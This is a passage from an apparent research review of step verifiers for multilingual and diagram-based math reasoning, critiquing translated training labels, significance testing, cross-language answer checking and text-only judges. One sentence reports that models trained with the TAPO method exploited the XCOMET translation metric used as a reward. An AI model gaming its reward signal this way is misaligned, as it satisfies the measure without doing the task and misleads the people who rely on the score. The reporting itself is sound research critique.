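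The only check Wang and colleagues report on their translations is that the number of steps matched. Other projects have checked theirs more thoroughly, though for much smaller datasets. For the benchmark *PolyMath* (2025), language experts corrected GPT-4o's draft translations and counted the errors that changed a problem's meaning. For *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026), a generator of reasoning problems, two native speakers graded each sample in ten languages, but nobody graded the samples in Bengali, Telugu or Swahili, where such errors are probably more common.

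Nobody could check millions of translated steps by hand, but checking a few hundred per language would be enough to estimate the error rate. Peter and colleagues also describe a partly automatic way to find mistranslated questions. They flagged a question if most strong models failed it, then translated it again and tested whether the models could now solve it. This would work for training questions, which have known answers, but wouldn't find errors in the steps. The method also missed a question in which "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", because most models guessed what the question meant.

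Some of the labels were unreliable even in English, because slightly more than half of the examples use Monte Carlo labels from Math-Shepherd. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), keeping only the labels on which different methods agree can make such data more reliable.

### Gains over the English verifier

The table compares the English and seven-language verifiers on best-of-64, averaged over all 11 test languages. The gains come from the unrounded averages. The standard error is s/√11, where s is the standard deviation of the 11 per-language gains.

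| Benchmark and generator | English verifier (%) | Seven-language verifier (%) | Gain (points) | Standard error | Gain without Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, Mistral | 65.2 | 65.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| MGSM, Llama | 68.8 | 71.9 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| MGSM, DeepSeek | 74.0 | 75.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| MATH500, Mistral | 39.4 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| MATH500, Llama | 40.9 | 41.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
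| MATH500, DeepSeek | 50.2 | 51.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Only the gain with Llama on MGSM is clearly larger than the noise, at about three standard errors. The gains with Llama and DeepSeek on MATH500 are close to two standard errors, just short of the 2.2 that a conventional significance test requires with 11 languages. The other three gains could easily be due to chance. This test also overstates the evidence, because the languages share the same problems and the same two training runs.

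Wang and colleagues write that the multilingual verifier "consistently outperforms" the others. It scored higher than the English verifier in 41 of the 66 combinations of language, generator and benchmark, lower in 20 and the same in 5. They give no error bars. According to Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, researchers at Cohere and Google have complained that multilingual evaluations rarely include significance tests and often use fewer than 500 prompts per language.

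Much of the improvement on MGSM comes from Swahili, where the seven-language verifier gained 6.0 points with Mistral, 9.2 with Llama and 11.6 with DeepSeek. These gains close 68% to 85% of the gap between the English verifier and the one trained on Swahili alone. Without Swahili, the average gain with DeepSeek shrinks to 0.4 points and the one with Mistral becomes a small loss. Llama's gain depends less on Swahili, because the seven-language verifier also gained 8.4 points in Bengali and 5.6 in German.

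Adding other languages doesn't appear to have made the verifier worse at English. Its English score fell by 1.2 to 2.0 points on MGSM, which is three to five problems, but rose by 1.2 to 2.0 points on MATH500.

Averaged over the six combinations of generator and benchmark, the gain was 1.2 points in the four languages without step labels and 1.1 points in the seven with them. Labels in the language being tested therefore can't be the whole explanation. Training on the same solution in seven languages may have stopped the verifier from relying on English wording, or the verifier may have improved because it had more training. An English verifier trained for as many updates, perhaps on paraphrased solutions, would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

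### How many languages and how much English

Wang and colleagues tested how many languages a verifier needs by dividing a fixed total of training examples evenly among one to seven languages. They evaluated the resulting verifiers on MGSM with the Llama generator. Average accuracy rose with the number of training languages up to five and then stopped improving, although the best number varied between test languages.

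They attribute this to having less data for each language. If the fixed total was the 849,000 examples in a single version, each language would get about 170,000 examples in a five-language mixture and 121,000 in a seven-language one.

The evidence that five is the best number is weak. Each result averages the verifiers trained on a given number of languages. There are 21 ways to choose five of the seven languages but only one way to choose all seven, so the seven-language result probably depends on a single training run. The rise up to five languages is also hard to interpret, because larger mixtures are more likely to include Swahili. If the group used every possible combination, one in seven of the single-language verifiers were trained on Swahili labels, compared with five in seven of the five-language verifiers. The Swahili labels alone could account for part of the rise.

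*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of reinforcement learning, supports the idea that a fixed training budget can be spread over too many languages. It trained nine models with rewards for correct final answers, using 500 training steps in each run. On new examples of the training tasks, accuracy in Swahili rose by 32.2 points after training in Swahili alone, by 20.7 after training in 11 languages together and by 17.3 after training in English alone. The tasks were different and there was no step verifier, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but they suggest that a language like Swahili may need more than an equal share of the data.

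Wang and colleagues also varied the share of English in the training data, dividing the rest evenly among the other six languages. Even 1% English noticeably improved average accuracy, particularly in the languages without step labels. Most of the improvement came before English reached half of the data, and after that accuracy fell slightly. A mixture with 70% English still did better than English alone.

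It isn't clear why so little English should help. The English examples are the only ones that weren't machine-translated, and the backbone is already good at English mathematics, so a few thousand of them might be enough for it to learn what the labels mean. But the paper reports no repeated runs, so the difference between 0% and 1% English could partly reflect random variation in training. An equal split among seven languages already includes 14% English, so these results give little reason to change it.

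### Fine-tuning method, number of candidates and early mistakes

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the backbone. LoRA trains far fewer parameters by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to some of them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-8 correction has about 66,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Wang and colleagues applied LoRA of this rank to the backbone's attention layers. Fully fine-tuned verifiers did better than those trained with LoRA, whether the training data was in English or in seven languages, and the difference was larger on MATH500 than on MGSM. Training on seven languages also beat training on English when the verifiers used LoRA.

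The comparison with full fine-tuning may be unfair to LoRA. LoRA training used 64 examples per update instead of 8 and three epochs instead of two, so it made only about a fifth as many updates on the same data. It also used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, though LoRA usually works better with a higher one.

The group also varied the number of candidates from 2 to 64 on MATH500 with the Llama generator. The seven-language verifier stayed ahead of the English and single-language verifiers, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. This is plausible, because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look convincing, which gives a better verifier more chances to reject them. The lead was still small with 64 candidates. The averages over the seven training languages were 44.8% for the seven-language verifier, 43.6% for the English one and 43.3% for the single-language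 ones.

Wang and colleagues also compared where each verifier makes its first mistake, using Russian solutions from the PRM800K test set on which all three kinds of verifier had failed. They grouped the first wrong judgements into steps 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15. The seven-language verifier made a smaller share of its first mistakes in the early steps and a slightly larger share in the later ones. They suggest this verifier may be less likely to let errors propagate through the reasoning.

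That explanation doesn't fit best-of-N very well, because the solution is complete before the verifier scores it, so a wrong score on step 3 doesn't change step 4. Early mistakes would matter more in guided search, which the paper doesn't test. The result also covers only one language and cases in which every verifier failed. It describes how the first mistakes are distributed, which doesn't show whether the seven-language verifier makes fewer of them overall.

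### Step labels against outcome labels

Since outcome labels are much easier to obtain, Wang and colleagues also trained an outcome verifier on the seven languages, with the same backbone. They conclude that the step verifier outperforms both the outcome verifier and majority voting "across all languages and generators", but their averages don't quite support that. The table shows best-of-64 accuracy in percent.

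| Benchmark and generator | Majority voting, all 11 languages | Outcome verifier, all 11 | Step verifier, all 11 | Outcome verifier, four new languages | Step verifier, four new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, Mistral | 56.51 | 64.84 | 65.45 | 44.60 | 45.10 |
| MGSM, Llama | 63.13 | 65.20 | 71.93 | 43.80 | 54.30 |
| MGSM, DeepSeek | 70.76 | 74.44 | 75.42 | 66.45 | 66.50 |
| MATH500, Mistral | 29.20 | 39.54 | 39.55 | 34.25 | 33.30 |
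| MATH500, Llama | 30.60 | 40.49 | 41.71 | 35.85 | 36.35 |
| MATH500, DeepSeek | 44.96 | 50.96 | 51.25 | 42.95 | 43.70 |

With Mistral on MATH500, the step and outcome verifiers are tied across all 11 languages, and the outcome verifier is about one point ahead in the four languages that neither had seen. The step verifier's lead across all 11 languages is 1.2 points or less for every combination of generator and benchmark except Llama on MGSM, where it is 6.7 points. The outcome verifier did unusually badly there, barely beating majority voting in the four unseen languages. Llama on MGSM also produced the step verifier's largest gain over the English verifier, so this one combination strongly influences both of the paper's main conclusions.

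Training an outcome verifier on seven languages was about as useful as training a step verifier on English alone. Each verifier had the higher average in three of the six combinations. A developer who can't get step labels in other languages could do nearly as well in most of these tests with labels for final answers.

Translation may also introduce fewer errors into outcome labels than into step labels. If NLLB mistranslates a number in the third step, the label on that step may become wrong, but the label on the whole solution stays correct because it depends only on whether the final answer matches the answer key. The outcome label would become wrong only if the question or the final answer were mistranslated.

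### Reinforcement learning with the seven-language verifier

Wang and colleagues also used the verifier to provide rewards for training the Llama generator further. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes high-reward outputs more likely while limiting how much the model changes in each update. The step verifier gave a reward at the end of every step. In a separate run for comparison, the outcome verifier gave one reward at the end of the solution. The training problems came from the MetaMathQA dataset. The table shows single-answer accuracy on MGSM, in percent.

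| Test languages | Before PPO | PPO with outcome verifier | PPO with step verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with step labels | 64.23 | 64.97 | 67.71 |
| Four without | 42.10 | 39.90 | 41.10 |
| All 11 | 56.18 | 55.85 | 58.04 |

Training with the step verifier raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, or about two standard errors by the same calculation as before. All of the average gain came from the seven languages in the verifier's training data, where accuracy rose by 3.5 points. In the other four, accuracy fell by one point. Swahili accuracy improved most, from 33.6% to 41.2%, while German and Thai didn't change. In best-of-N, by contrast, the verifier was clearly better than majority voting in the four languages missing from its training data as well.

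The fall was entirely in Bengali, where accuracy dropped from 45.2% to 40.4%. The step labels probably didn't cause it, because the run with the outcome verifier also lost 4.0 points there. The drop amounts to 12 of the 250 problems, or about one standard error if the two scores are treated as independent, so it may be chance. But a real loss in one language wouldn't be surprising, since Dobler and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually improved accuracy across languages, but that training some models in some languages caused large losses in other languages.

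Answer extraction is another possible cause. Peter and colleagues found that models often write Bengali answers in Bengali numerals, which a simple extraction program may miss. After they corrected the answer extraction and the faulty questions, one Gemma model's Bengali score rose from 45.2% to 91.2%. If PPO led the Llama model to use Bengali numerals more often, its score could have fallen without any change in its mathematical ability. Wang and colleagues don't describe how they extracted answers.

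The paper has no PPO run with the English verifier as the reward, so the experiment can't show whether training the verifier on seven languages helped. MetaMathQA is an English dataset, and the paper doesn't mention translating it. If the generator trained on English problems, the verifier was probably scoring mostly English solutions, and an English verifier might have worked just as well. Limited computing power also meant the group sampled only one response per problem during training, so a larger run might give a different result.

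### Step labels in other languages since 2025

Few later step-label datasets or step verifiers seem to exist for languages other than English. Most recent work on multilingual rewards concerns other kinds of checker. For example, *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* studies programs that compare final answers in Japanese, English and Chinese. The judge model *MR3* was trained on 72 languages, far more than any step verifier, but it evaluates responses in general rather than steps specifically.

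Work on single languages is also scarce. *RusFinChain* (Arabov, 2026) introduced a Russian benchmark for checkable reasoning steps in finance. It could help test a step verifier on Russian text, but it doesn't provide one.

Future datasets could avoid translating solutions. Rajaee and colleagues translated only the questions for their outcome verifier, then had models write new solutions in each language. Monte Carlo labelling could add step labels to solutions like these. The steps would contain no translation errors, although a mistranslated question could still make the labels wrong. The main difficulty would be finding a model that can complete partial solutions well enough in languages such as Swahili or Telugu.

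## Language-dependent errors and the use of English as a reference

Because step labels are scarce outside English, many multilingual methods use English material instead, such as a reference solution or a pool of candidates. These methods still need a checker, which can be less reliable in one language than in another.

### How errors can depend on the language

A checker makes a false negative when it rejects something correct and a false positive when it accepts something wrong. The rate of either error can vary between languages for reasons unrelated to mathematics. A program may not recognize how a model writes its answers in one language, and a verifier may make errors in a language that was rare in its backbone's pretraining data.

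A verifier's scores may also be lower overall in some languages. Best-of-N within one language can still work, but comparisons between languages become unreliable. Suppose a step verifier gives correct steps 0.9 and wrong steps 0.45 in English, but 0.4 and 0.1 in Telugu. Ranking English and Telugu candidates together would then place a wrong English step above a correct Telugu one.

### Correct answers that a program rejects

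*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* measured how the errors of final-answer checkers differ between English, Japanese and Chinese, so its error rates don't apply to step verifiers. The researchers used 80 MGSM problems per language and sampled eight solutions to each problem from each of three models. Their main checker accepted an answer only if it matched the answer key character for character. To find its mistakes, they compared its results with those of a more careful program that first converts numbers to a standard form.

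They summarize the difference between languages as the verifier language bias, or VLB. For an error rate m(l) in language l, it is

$$\mathrm{VLB}(m)=\max_l m(l)-\min_l m(l)$$

The table shows the percentage of correct answers that the exact-match checker rejected, with the VLB in percentage points.

| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese | VLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 14.3 | 11.1 | 23.4 |
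| Qwen3-8B | 12.2 | 64.2 | 7.3 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.2 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 25.8 |

The false-positive rate was zero for every model and language. Exact matching almost guarantees this, since an answer identical to the key is correct. A trained step verifier could still produce false positives.

The false negatives came from formatting that differed by model and language. The checker rejected 308 correct Japanese answers from Qwen3-8B, and 307 of them had angle brackets around the number. Markdown or mathematical formatting marks accounted for 98% of Qwen3-4B's rejected English answers and 93% of Llama's. A check that compared only the numbers would have accepted 70% to 95% of the rejected answers in each model's worst language. When Qwen3-8B was required and fine-tuned to give a bare number, the VLB fell to zero on a test of only 20 problems. Its accuracy was still 15 points lower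 in Japanese than in English, so formatting was not the only problem.

The Monte Carlo labels used to train step verifiers depend on the same kind of answer check. Qwen3-8B solved 75.0% of the Japanese problems, but exact matching would give it a score of only 27%. If Qwen3-8B served as the completer, a sound first step in Japanese would get an average soft label of about 0.27 instead of 0.75. In English, the label would fall only from 0.95 to 0.83. A verifier trained on these labels would learn to rate sound Japanese steps as probably wrong.

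General language models used as judges make less predictable errors. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had four open models score texts from 1 to 5 in 27 languages. Most of the texts were human-written references that should score well. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. On mathematics, language explained only 1% of the variation in scores, while the choice of judge explained 22%. However, the test had only eight mathematics problems per language and all the solutions were correct, so it can't show whether judges miss more errors in some languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, found that relying on a single judge is widespread. Conclusions from one judge are hard to generalize, since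 Mehrabi's group found such different results for different judges.

### Do the signs of good reasoning carry over?

A step verifier trained on English may learn features that merely tend to accompany correct reasoning, such as steps that double-check a result. It would then misjudge solutions in languages where those features don't predict success. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) tested 16 such features in ten languages. They ran four open reasoning models on a corrected version of MGSM and on 60 AIME problems, and made sure each model reasoned in the language of the question.

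The features included the number of steps, whether each step follows from the steps it depends on (validity), and the share of steps that contribute directly to the final answer (direct utility). For each feature and language, the group fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether the final answer is correct. They then compared the predicted accuracy at one standard deviation above and below the feature's mean.

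Most features correlated with accuracy in the same direction in English and in the other languages taken together. Valid and useful steps were generally associated with correct answers, and expressions of confusion with wrong ones. The number of steps hardly mattered. But some individual languages differed from English. On MGSM, more self-checking was associated with higher accuracy in English but lower accuracy in Swahili and Telugu. On AIME, validity was a very strong predictor of accuracy in English but was negatively associated with it in some other languages.

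Less accurate measurement outside English is a more likely explanation for these results than valid steps actually making solutions worse in some languages. GPT-4o labelled the type of each step and the links between steps, and another model judged whether one step followed from another. Ki and colleagues checked a small sample of GPT-4o's labels by hand in some languages and found high agreement, but errors could remain elsewhere. Chance could also produce some reversals, because they ran over a thousand regressions, half of them on only 60 problems.

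The self-checking result may hold even if self-checking does no harm. A model that misunderstands a Swahili question may go back over it repeatedly and still fail, while in English, rechecking a step may more often catch a mistake. An English-trained verifier that rewards self-checking would then favour incorrect Swahili solutions, but nobody has shown that step verifiers do this. Comparing a verifier's scores for equally correct solutions with and without self-checking steps would be one way to test it.

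The group also used one feature at a time to choose among 32 candidate solutions. On AIME, choosing the solution with the highest direct utility improved accuracy by up to 10% over a random choice. Choosing the one most similar to an English solution gave small gains that were not statistically significant. On MGSM, most features did little better than chance. The group used the same problems to identify promising features and to test them, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new problems.

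### Pooling candidates from several languages

*Best-of-L*, by Rajaee and colleagues, generates one solution in each of eight languages and uses a single outcome verifier to pick the highest-scoring one. To train the verifier, the group had three models solve translated GSM8K questions, labelled about 88,000 solutions by their final answers, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct 3B on them. They left out Swahili, Telugu and Bengali because the models did poorly in them, so the method remains untested in the languages where better performance is most needed.

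Pooling gave much better results than choosing among eight solutions in a single language, averaged over the languages, but it compares less favourably with English alone. The table shows accuracy on MGSM in percent.

| Generator | Verifier, eight languages | Verifier, eight English solutions | Majority vote, eight English solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse 8B | 83.2 | 87.2 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0 | 90.0 | 84.8 |
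| Ministral 8B | 87.6 | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.4 | 92.8 | 89.2 |
| Phi-3 7B | 92.8 | 94.0 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.2 | 83.2 | 79.2 |

For all six generators, the verifier did better when all eight solutions were in English. Even a majority vote among the English solutions, with no verifier, matched or beat the pooled method for four of the generators. However, pooling beat English when the budget was smaller than eight solutions.

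When a pool contained at least one correct solution, the verifier also picked a correct one slightly less often from mixed pools than from English pools, by 1 to 4 percentage points. This could be because scores aren't comparable across languages, or because the mixed pools contained more wrong solutions.

Pooling assumes that the question is available in every language, including English. If only the answer matters, solving the English version eight times is usually simpler. A step verifier could rank a mixed pool in the same way if its scores were comparable between languages. Wang and colleagues ranked candidates only within each language, so their results don't show whether the scores are comparable.

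*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* describes a method that uses a model's samples in other languages to choose among its solutions in the original language. For a Japanese question, the method considers only answers that the model reached in Japanese, then favours those that also appear often in its English and Chinese samples. It needs no answer key or trained verifier. Compared with a majority vote within each language, it raised average accuracy on MGSM from 86.7% to 89.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 77.6% to 86.7% for Llama. On 483 problems from MATH500, Qwen3-8B's Japanese accuracy rose from 47.8% to 66.3%. English majority voting reached 75.4% on the same problems, so the method is mainly useful when the user wants a solution in Japanese.

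Voting across languages assumes that a model makes different mistakes in different languages. It is hard to vote on individual steps, because two solutions may reach the same answer by different steps.

### Rewarding agreement with an English answer

In the method of Faisal, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multilingual Reasoning with Verifiable Semantics from a High-Resource Expert Model*, a strong model first answers each training question in English. A weaker model then answers the question in another language and gets a reward for agreeing with the English response:

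$$R=(R_{\text{answer}}+R_{\text{direct}}+R_{\text{translated}})\times R_{\text{format}}$$

The first term compares the final answers using COMET, a model that rates translations. The next two terms compare the reasoning using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. R_direct compares the reasoning in its original language with the English reference, and R_translated compares an English translation of the reasoning with the same reference. The format term is 1 if the response has the required structure and 0 otherwise.

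Training in eight languages with the group's method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MGSM accuracy from 68.9% to 77.1%. Fine-tuning on translated English responses raised it to 70.6%, and reinforcement learning with a multilingual preference reward model raised it to 71.3%. For Qwen3-32B, the group's method raised accuracy from 81.2% to 90.4%, but the preference reward model did almost as well, at 89.7%. The group didn't compare its method with a reward for correct final answers, the obvious alternative in mathematics.

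The method assumes that the English response is right, and the group acknowledge that the strong model's ability limits what the weaker one can learn. It also assumes that good reasoning resembles the reference. Similarity is a poor substitute for a step label because a correct solution by a different method may get a low reward, while a copy of the reference with one wrong number may get a high one, since the two texts mean nearly the same thing. Comparing each step with the matching reference step would not solve either problem.

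Translation metrics can also be unreliable as rewards. *TAPO* (2026), which trains models to translate a question into English before solving it, reports that models could exploit XCOMET, another translation metric. XCOMET also performed poorly on Telugu and Swahili.

### Giving a judge an English solution

Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *Gained In Translation*, also use an English reference, but have a language model make the comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on English solutions translated into 18 languages, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model wrote eight responses, and GPT-4o-mini chose the response in every pair that was closer in meaning to an English reference solution. A response's reward included the share of comparisons it won, along with rewards for a correct answer, the right format and the right language.

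To test the judge, the group combined the reasoning from one response with the final answer from another. They counted reasoning as correct if its original response had the correct answer, so these outcome labels don't show whether each step was right. The table shows the percentage of times the judge preferred the better response.

| Pair of responses | With English reference | Without |
|---|---|---|
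| Reasoning and answer both right, against both wrong | 85.8 | 76.4 |
| Both answers right, only one with right reasoning | 77.2 | 81.1 |
| Both answers wrong, only one with right reasoning | 59.9 | 46.5 |

The reference helped most when both answers were wrong, though 59.9% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It hurt when both answers were right. Perhaps the reference leads the judge to check the answer and examine the reasoning less closely, a tendency Taşaltı and colleagues observed in judges without a reference. This is a serious weakness in a step verifier, because one of the main reasons to check steps is to find bad reasoning behind a right answer.

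The reference improved training modestly. The model trained with it scored 75.3% on MGSM and 56.8% on MT-MATH100, compared with 74.2% and 53.6% for a model trained by the same judge without it. Training without a judge reached only 44.5% on MT-MATH100, so most of the benefit there seems to come from having a judge.

Like the similarity reward, this method needs a correct English solution for every training problem. It could be adapted to guided search by having the judge compare two possible next steps after the same partial solution. The reference would help less if the partial solution had already taken a different approach from the one in the reference.

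### The language in which a judge reasons

A judge that writes out its reasoning can do so in English even when the solution is in another language. *MR3*, which trains a general-purpose judge on 72 languages, compares three arrangements: instructions and reasoning both in English, instructions in the language of the text with reasoning in English, and both in the language of the text. The training data included only examples that a larger model had judged correctly under all three arrangements, so the arrangements had the same content.

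Using English for both the instructions and the reasoning worked best, followed closely by translated instructions with English reasoning. Reasoning in the language of the text did worst but improved most with training, and then beat the untrained models reasoning in English. English reasoning therefore seems a sensible default, unless the people reading the judge's explanations need them in another language.

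This approach needs no English solution, but the judge must be able to interpret the original text well enough to reason about it in English. It would be easy to apply to individual steps with a judge that writes a comment on each one. Most step verifiers output only scores, so there is no reasoning language to choose.

### Translating a solution before verifying it

The most direct way to use an English step verifier in another language is to translate the question and each step into English and score the translation. This requires no new step labels and keeps the division into steps. Direct tests of this approach with step verifiers are hard to find. Mehrabi and colleagues included translating before judging as one of their nine strategies, but used it only for translation and summarization tasks.

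The closest evidence comes from Faisal and colleagues, who tested their two reasoning comparisons separately. On MGSM, translating the reasoning first gave 73.5% accuracy, compared with 74.3% for direct comparison. Averaged over four benchmarks, translation gave 58.0% and direct comparison 57.7%. Translation made little difference, but the test measured similarity to a reference, which doesn't require finding a wrong step.

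Translating a question before solving it is a different task, and the results are mixed. In experiments by Sutawika and colleagues, translating first raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MT-MATH100 from 52.1% to 60.1% but barely changed it on MGSM.

Mistranslation can make correct steps look wrong, just as it can make translated step labels inaccurate. A language model used as a translator might also correct a faulty step, causing the verifier to miss the original error.

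Translating Swahili solutions into English before scoring them may be worth the risk of translation errors. With DeepSeek's solutions on MGSM, Wang and colleagues' English verifier chose correctly on at most 58% of the Swahili problems that had a correct candidate, compared with at least 96% in English. If it reached 96% on good translations, translation errors could cause wrong choices on almost 40% of those problems before the result was worse than using the original Swahili. The real margin is smaller, because the English pools probably contained more correct solutions, which made choosing easier. Translation would help little in German or Chinese, where the English verifier already does about as well as one trained on the language.

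One experiment that needs no training would be to translate the existing Swahili candidates into English, score them again with the English verifier, and compare its choices with the Swahili verifier's. Running it with both machine-translated questions and the English originals would show how much of any loss comes from translating the question.

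## Verifiers trained on text and problems with images

A verifier that can read Swahili has everything it needs to check a solution written in Swahili. When a problem includes a diagram, however, some of the facts are in the image, which a text-only verifier never receives. The verifier may still catch reasoning errors, where a step draws a wrong inference or miscalculates from what the solution has already stated. Perception errors, where a step misstates what the image shows, usually can't be detected from the text alone.

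### What a verifier can check without the diagram

Consider a problem adapted from an example by Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *RelPRM*. The diagram shows a right triangle with a hypotenuse of 20, a marked angle of 60° and an unknown side y next to that angle. The text of the question is just "Find y". A correct solution has four steps:

1. The hypotenuse is 20 and the marked angle is 60°.
2. Side y is adjacent to the marked angle.
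3. Therefore y = 20 cos 60°.
4. 20 cos 60° = 10.

If step 4 gave 11 instead, a text-only verifier could reject it by doing the arithmetic. It could also reject a third step that used the sine, because step 2 says y is adjacent and the sine gives the opposite side. But suppose step 2 says y is opposite the marked angle, and the solution then calculates 20 sin 60°, or about 17.3. Every later step follows correctly from a false statement about the diagram. Without the image, the best possible score for step 2 is the probability that y is opposite in a problem worded like this one. If both arrangements are equally common, "adjacent" and "opposite" should each get 0.5.

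A text-only verifier could still be useful in best-of-N selection. Suppose that three of eight candidates are correct, three misread the side in the image and two miscalculate. Choosing at random gives a correct answer 37.5% of the time. A text-only verifier that rejects both miscalculations but can't separate the other six raises this to 50%, and a perfect verifier with the image raises it to 100%.

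Error detection is harder. A verifier trained on text problems has learned to compare a solution with the question, and this question doesn't include 20 or 60°, so the verifier might mark step 1 as unsupported in every solution, including the correct ones.

Sometimes the text alone is enough to find the answer or rule out a wrong one. If the question is multiple choice and 17.3 is not an option, the misreading is easy to spot. For this reason, Ruan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) excluded from *VLRMBench* questions that a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) could answer without the image. A text-only verifier's success on an unfiltered benchmark might come partly from such questions.

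### Dropping the image or replacing it with a caption

No published study seems to have directly tested a text-only mathematics verifier, such as the one Zhang and colleagues released, on solutions to diagram problems. Ruan and colleagues tested 26 judges, *MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 12, *ViLBench* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven and *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 11, and all of them were vision-language models.

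Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, using a text-only preference reward model that was not built for mathematics. They first gave it only the question and the response, then added a caption that a vision-language model had written with the question in mind. They also merged the two models' weights to produce a judge that takes images without further training, and tested it with and without the image.

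In VL-RewardBench, a judge chooses the better of two responses to a question about an image. The other tests use best-of-8. TextVQA has questions about writing in photographs, and MMMU-Pro has college-level questions from many subjects. In the vision version of MMMU-Pro, the question is part of the image. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the merging method that did best on VL-RewardBench.

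| Judge | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro, standard | MMMU-Pro, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 | 29.2 | 18.4 |
| Text-only reward model | 38.9 | 42.6 | 29.8 | 21.4 |
| Text-only reward model with caption | 43.8 | 43.2 | 30.9 | 23.4 |
| Merged model with image | 59.7 | 58.8 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
| Merged model without image | 44.5 | 36.2 | 32.1 | 20.8 |

The text-only model did worse than chance on TextVQA and VL-RewardBench. Its lowest score, 31.4%, was on the VL-RewardBench pairs that test for hallucination, meaning descriptions of things not in the image. Invented details may make a response look more thorough to a judge that can't check them. But the lack of images does not fully explain the low scores, since the vision-language model scored only 42.9% on VL-RewardBench when it judged the pairs itself with the image.

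Judging without the image works better where reasoning matters more. On the reasoning pairs in VL-RewardBench, the text-only model scored 54.1% without captions and 57.2% with them, while the merged model scored 61.0% with the image. On the standard version of MMMU-Pro, removing the image improved the scores of all five merged models that Li and colleagues tested, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. They suggest that judging these answers depends more on whether the text is coherent than on visual understanding. But none of the judges in the table beat a random choice by more than 3 points on that version, so the result may reflect weak judges as much as unnecessary images.

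Captions helped only modestly, but the experiment may understate how much they can help. The same vision-language model wrote the captions and the best-of-8 candidates, so it could easily misread an image the same way twice. In the triangle problem, a caption that labels y as the opposite side would lead a text-only verifier to reject the correct solution and accept the wrong one. A caption from a stronger or different model would be more likely to expose the mistake, but it would also have to mention the relevant detail. A caption that reads only "a right triangle with a 60° angle" would not help.

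Testing a mathematics step verifier in the same way would take relatively little work because VisualProcessBench already has human labels for almost 27,000 steps. Researchers could score those steps with a text-only verifier, once with no image and once with captions, and report perception errors and reasoning errors separately.

### Evidence from judges that receive the image

Until someone runs that test, results from judges that receive the image give some idea of what to expect. Tu and colleagues had seven vision-language models score each step of GPT-4o's solutions to MathVerse problems. MathVerse presents each problem in several versions, some with much of the diagram's information written out in the text. Choosing solutions by their step scores raised accuracy from 58.9% to 62.0% on the text-dominant versions but lowered it from 51.0% to 48.9% on the visual-dominant versions.

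The fall doesn't prove that the judges chose badly, because the baseline was GPT-4o's greedy answer, which may have been better than its average sampled solution. Still, the judges were clearly more useful when the text contained the necessary facts. A text-only verifier would probably also help on the text-dominant versions, but there is little reason to expect it to help on the others.

Ruan and colleagues tested whether judges could find errors that GPT-4o had inserted into correct solutions. Open models with more than 40 billion parameters averaged an F1 of 53.8 on general errors, 51.3 on errors in numbers and symbols, and 23.4 on errors in spatial relationships. The spatial test had only 126 samples. Its score may be lower partly because their F1 gives extra weight to whichever kind of step is rarer, and the share of wrong steps can differ between tests. Gui and colleagues found a similar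 contrast in a more controlled comparison. A verifier with access to the image ranked 95% of calculation pairs correctly but only 64% of pairs about visual relations.

Ai and colleagues had judges name the type of each error in solutions by ten vision-language models. GPT-4o identified 40.9% of numerical errors but only 9.6% of errors in interpreting the image. An 8-billion-parameter model that the group fine-tuned for the task did better on visual errors (31.0%) than on numerical ones (22.1%), so the gap is not inevitable. These figures understate how often judges detect errors, since a judge can notice that a step is wrong but name the wrong type.

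Experts who labelled the same solutions found that reasoning errors were the most common, followed by errors of visual interpretation and calculation. A text-only verifier could therefore, in principle, catch a large share of vision-language models' mistakes. The share would be smaller on diagram problems alone, because the benchmark also includes problems with no image.

### The blindfolded-reasoner test

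Another way to separate seeing from reasoning is to have a model write down what it sees, then test whether a solver without the image could answer the question. In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Haozhe Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this test in training a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. The model writes its solution in alternating blocks of visual facts and reasoning. A text-only model with 14 billion parameters, the "blindfolded reasoner", then receives the question and the visual facts, but not the image or the original reasoning. The visual facts get a reward of 1 if this second model reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

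When the final answer is wrong, this result determines how heavily training penalizes the visual blocks. If the blindfolded reasoner succeeded, the facts were probably adequate and the reasoning was at fault, so training reduces the penalty. If it failed, training increases the penalty. In the triangle example, a description that wrongly calls y the opposite side would lead the reasoner to 17.3, and training would correctly penalize the description more.

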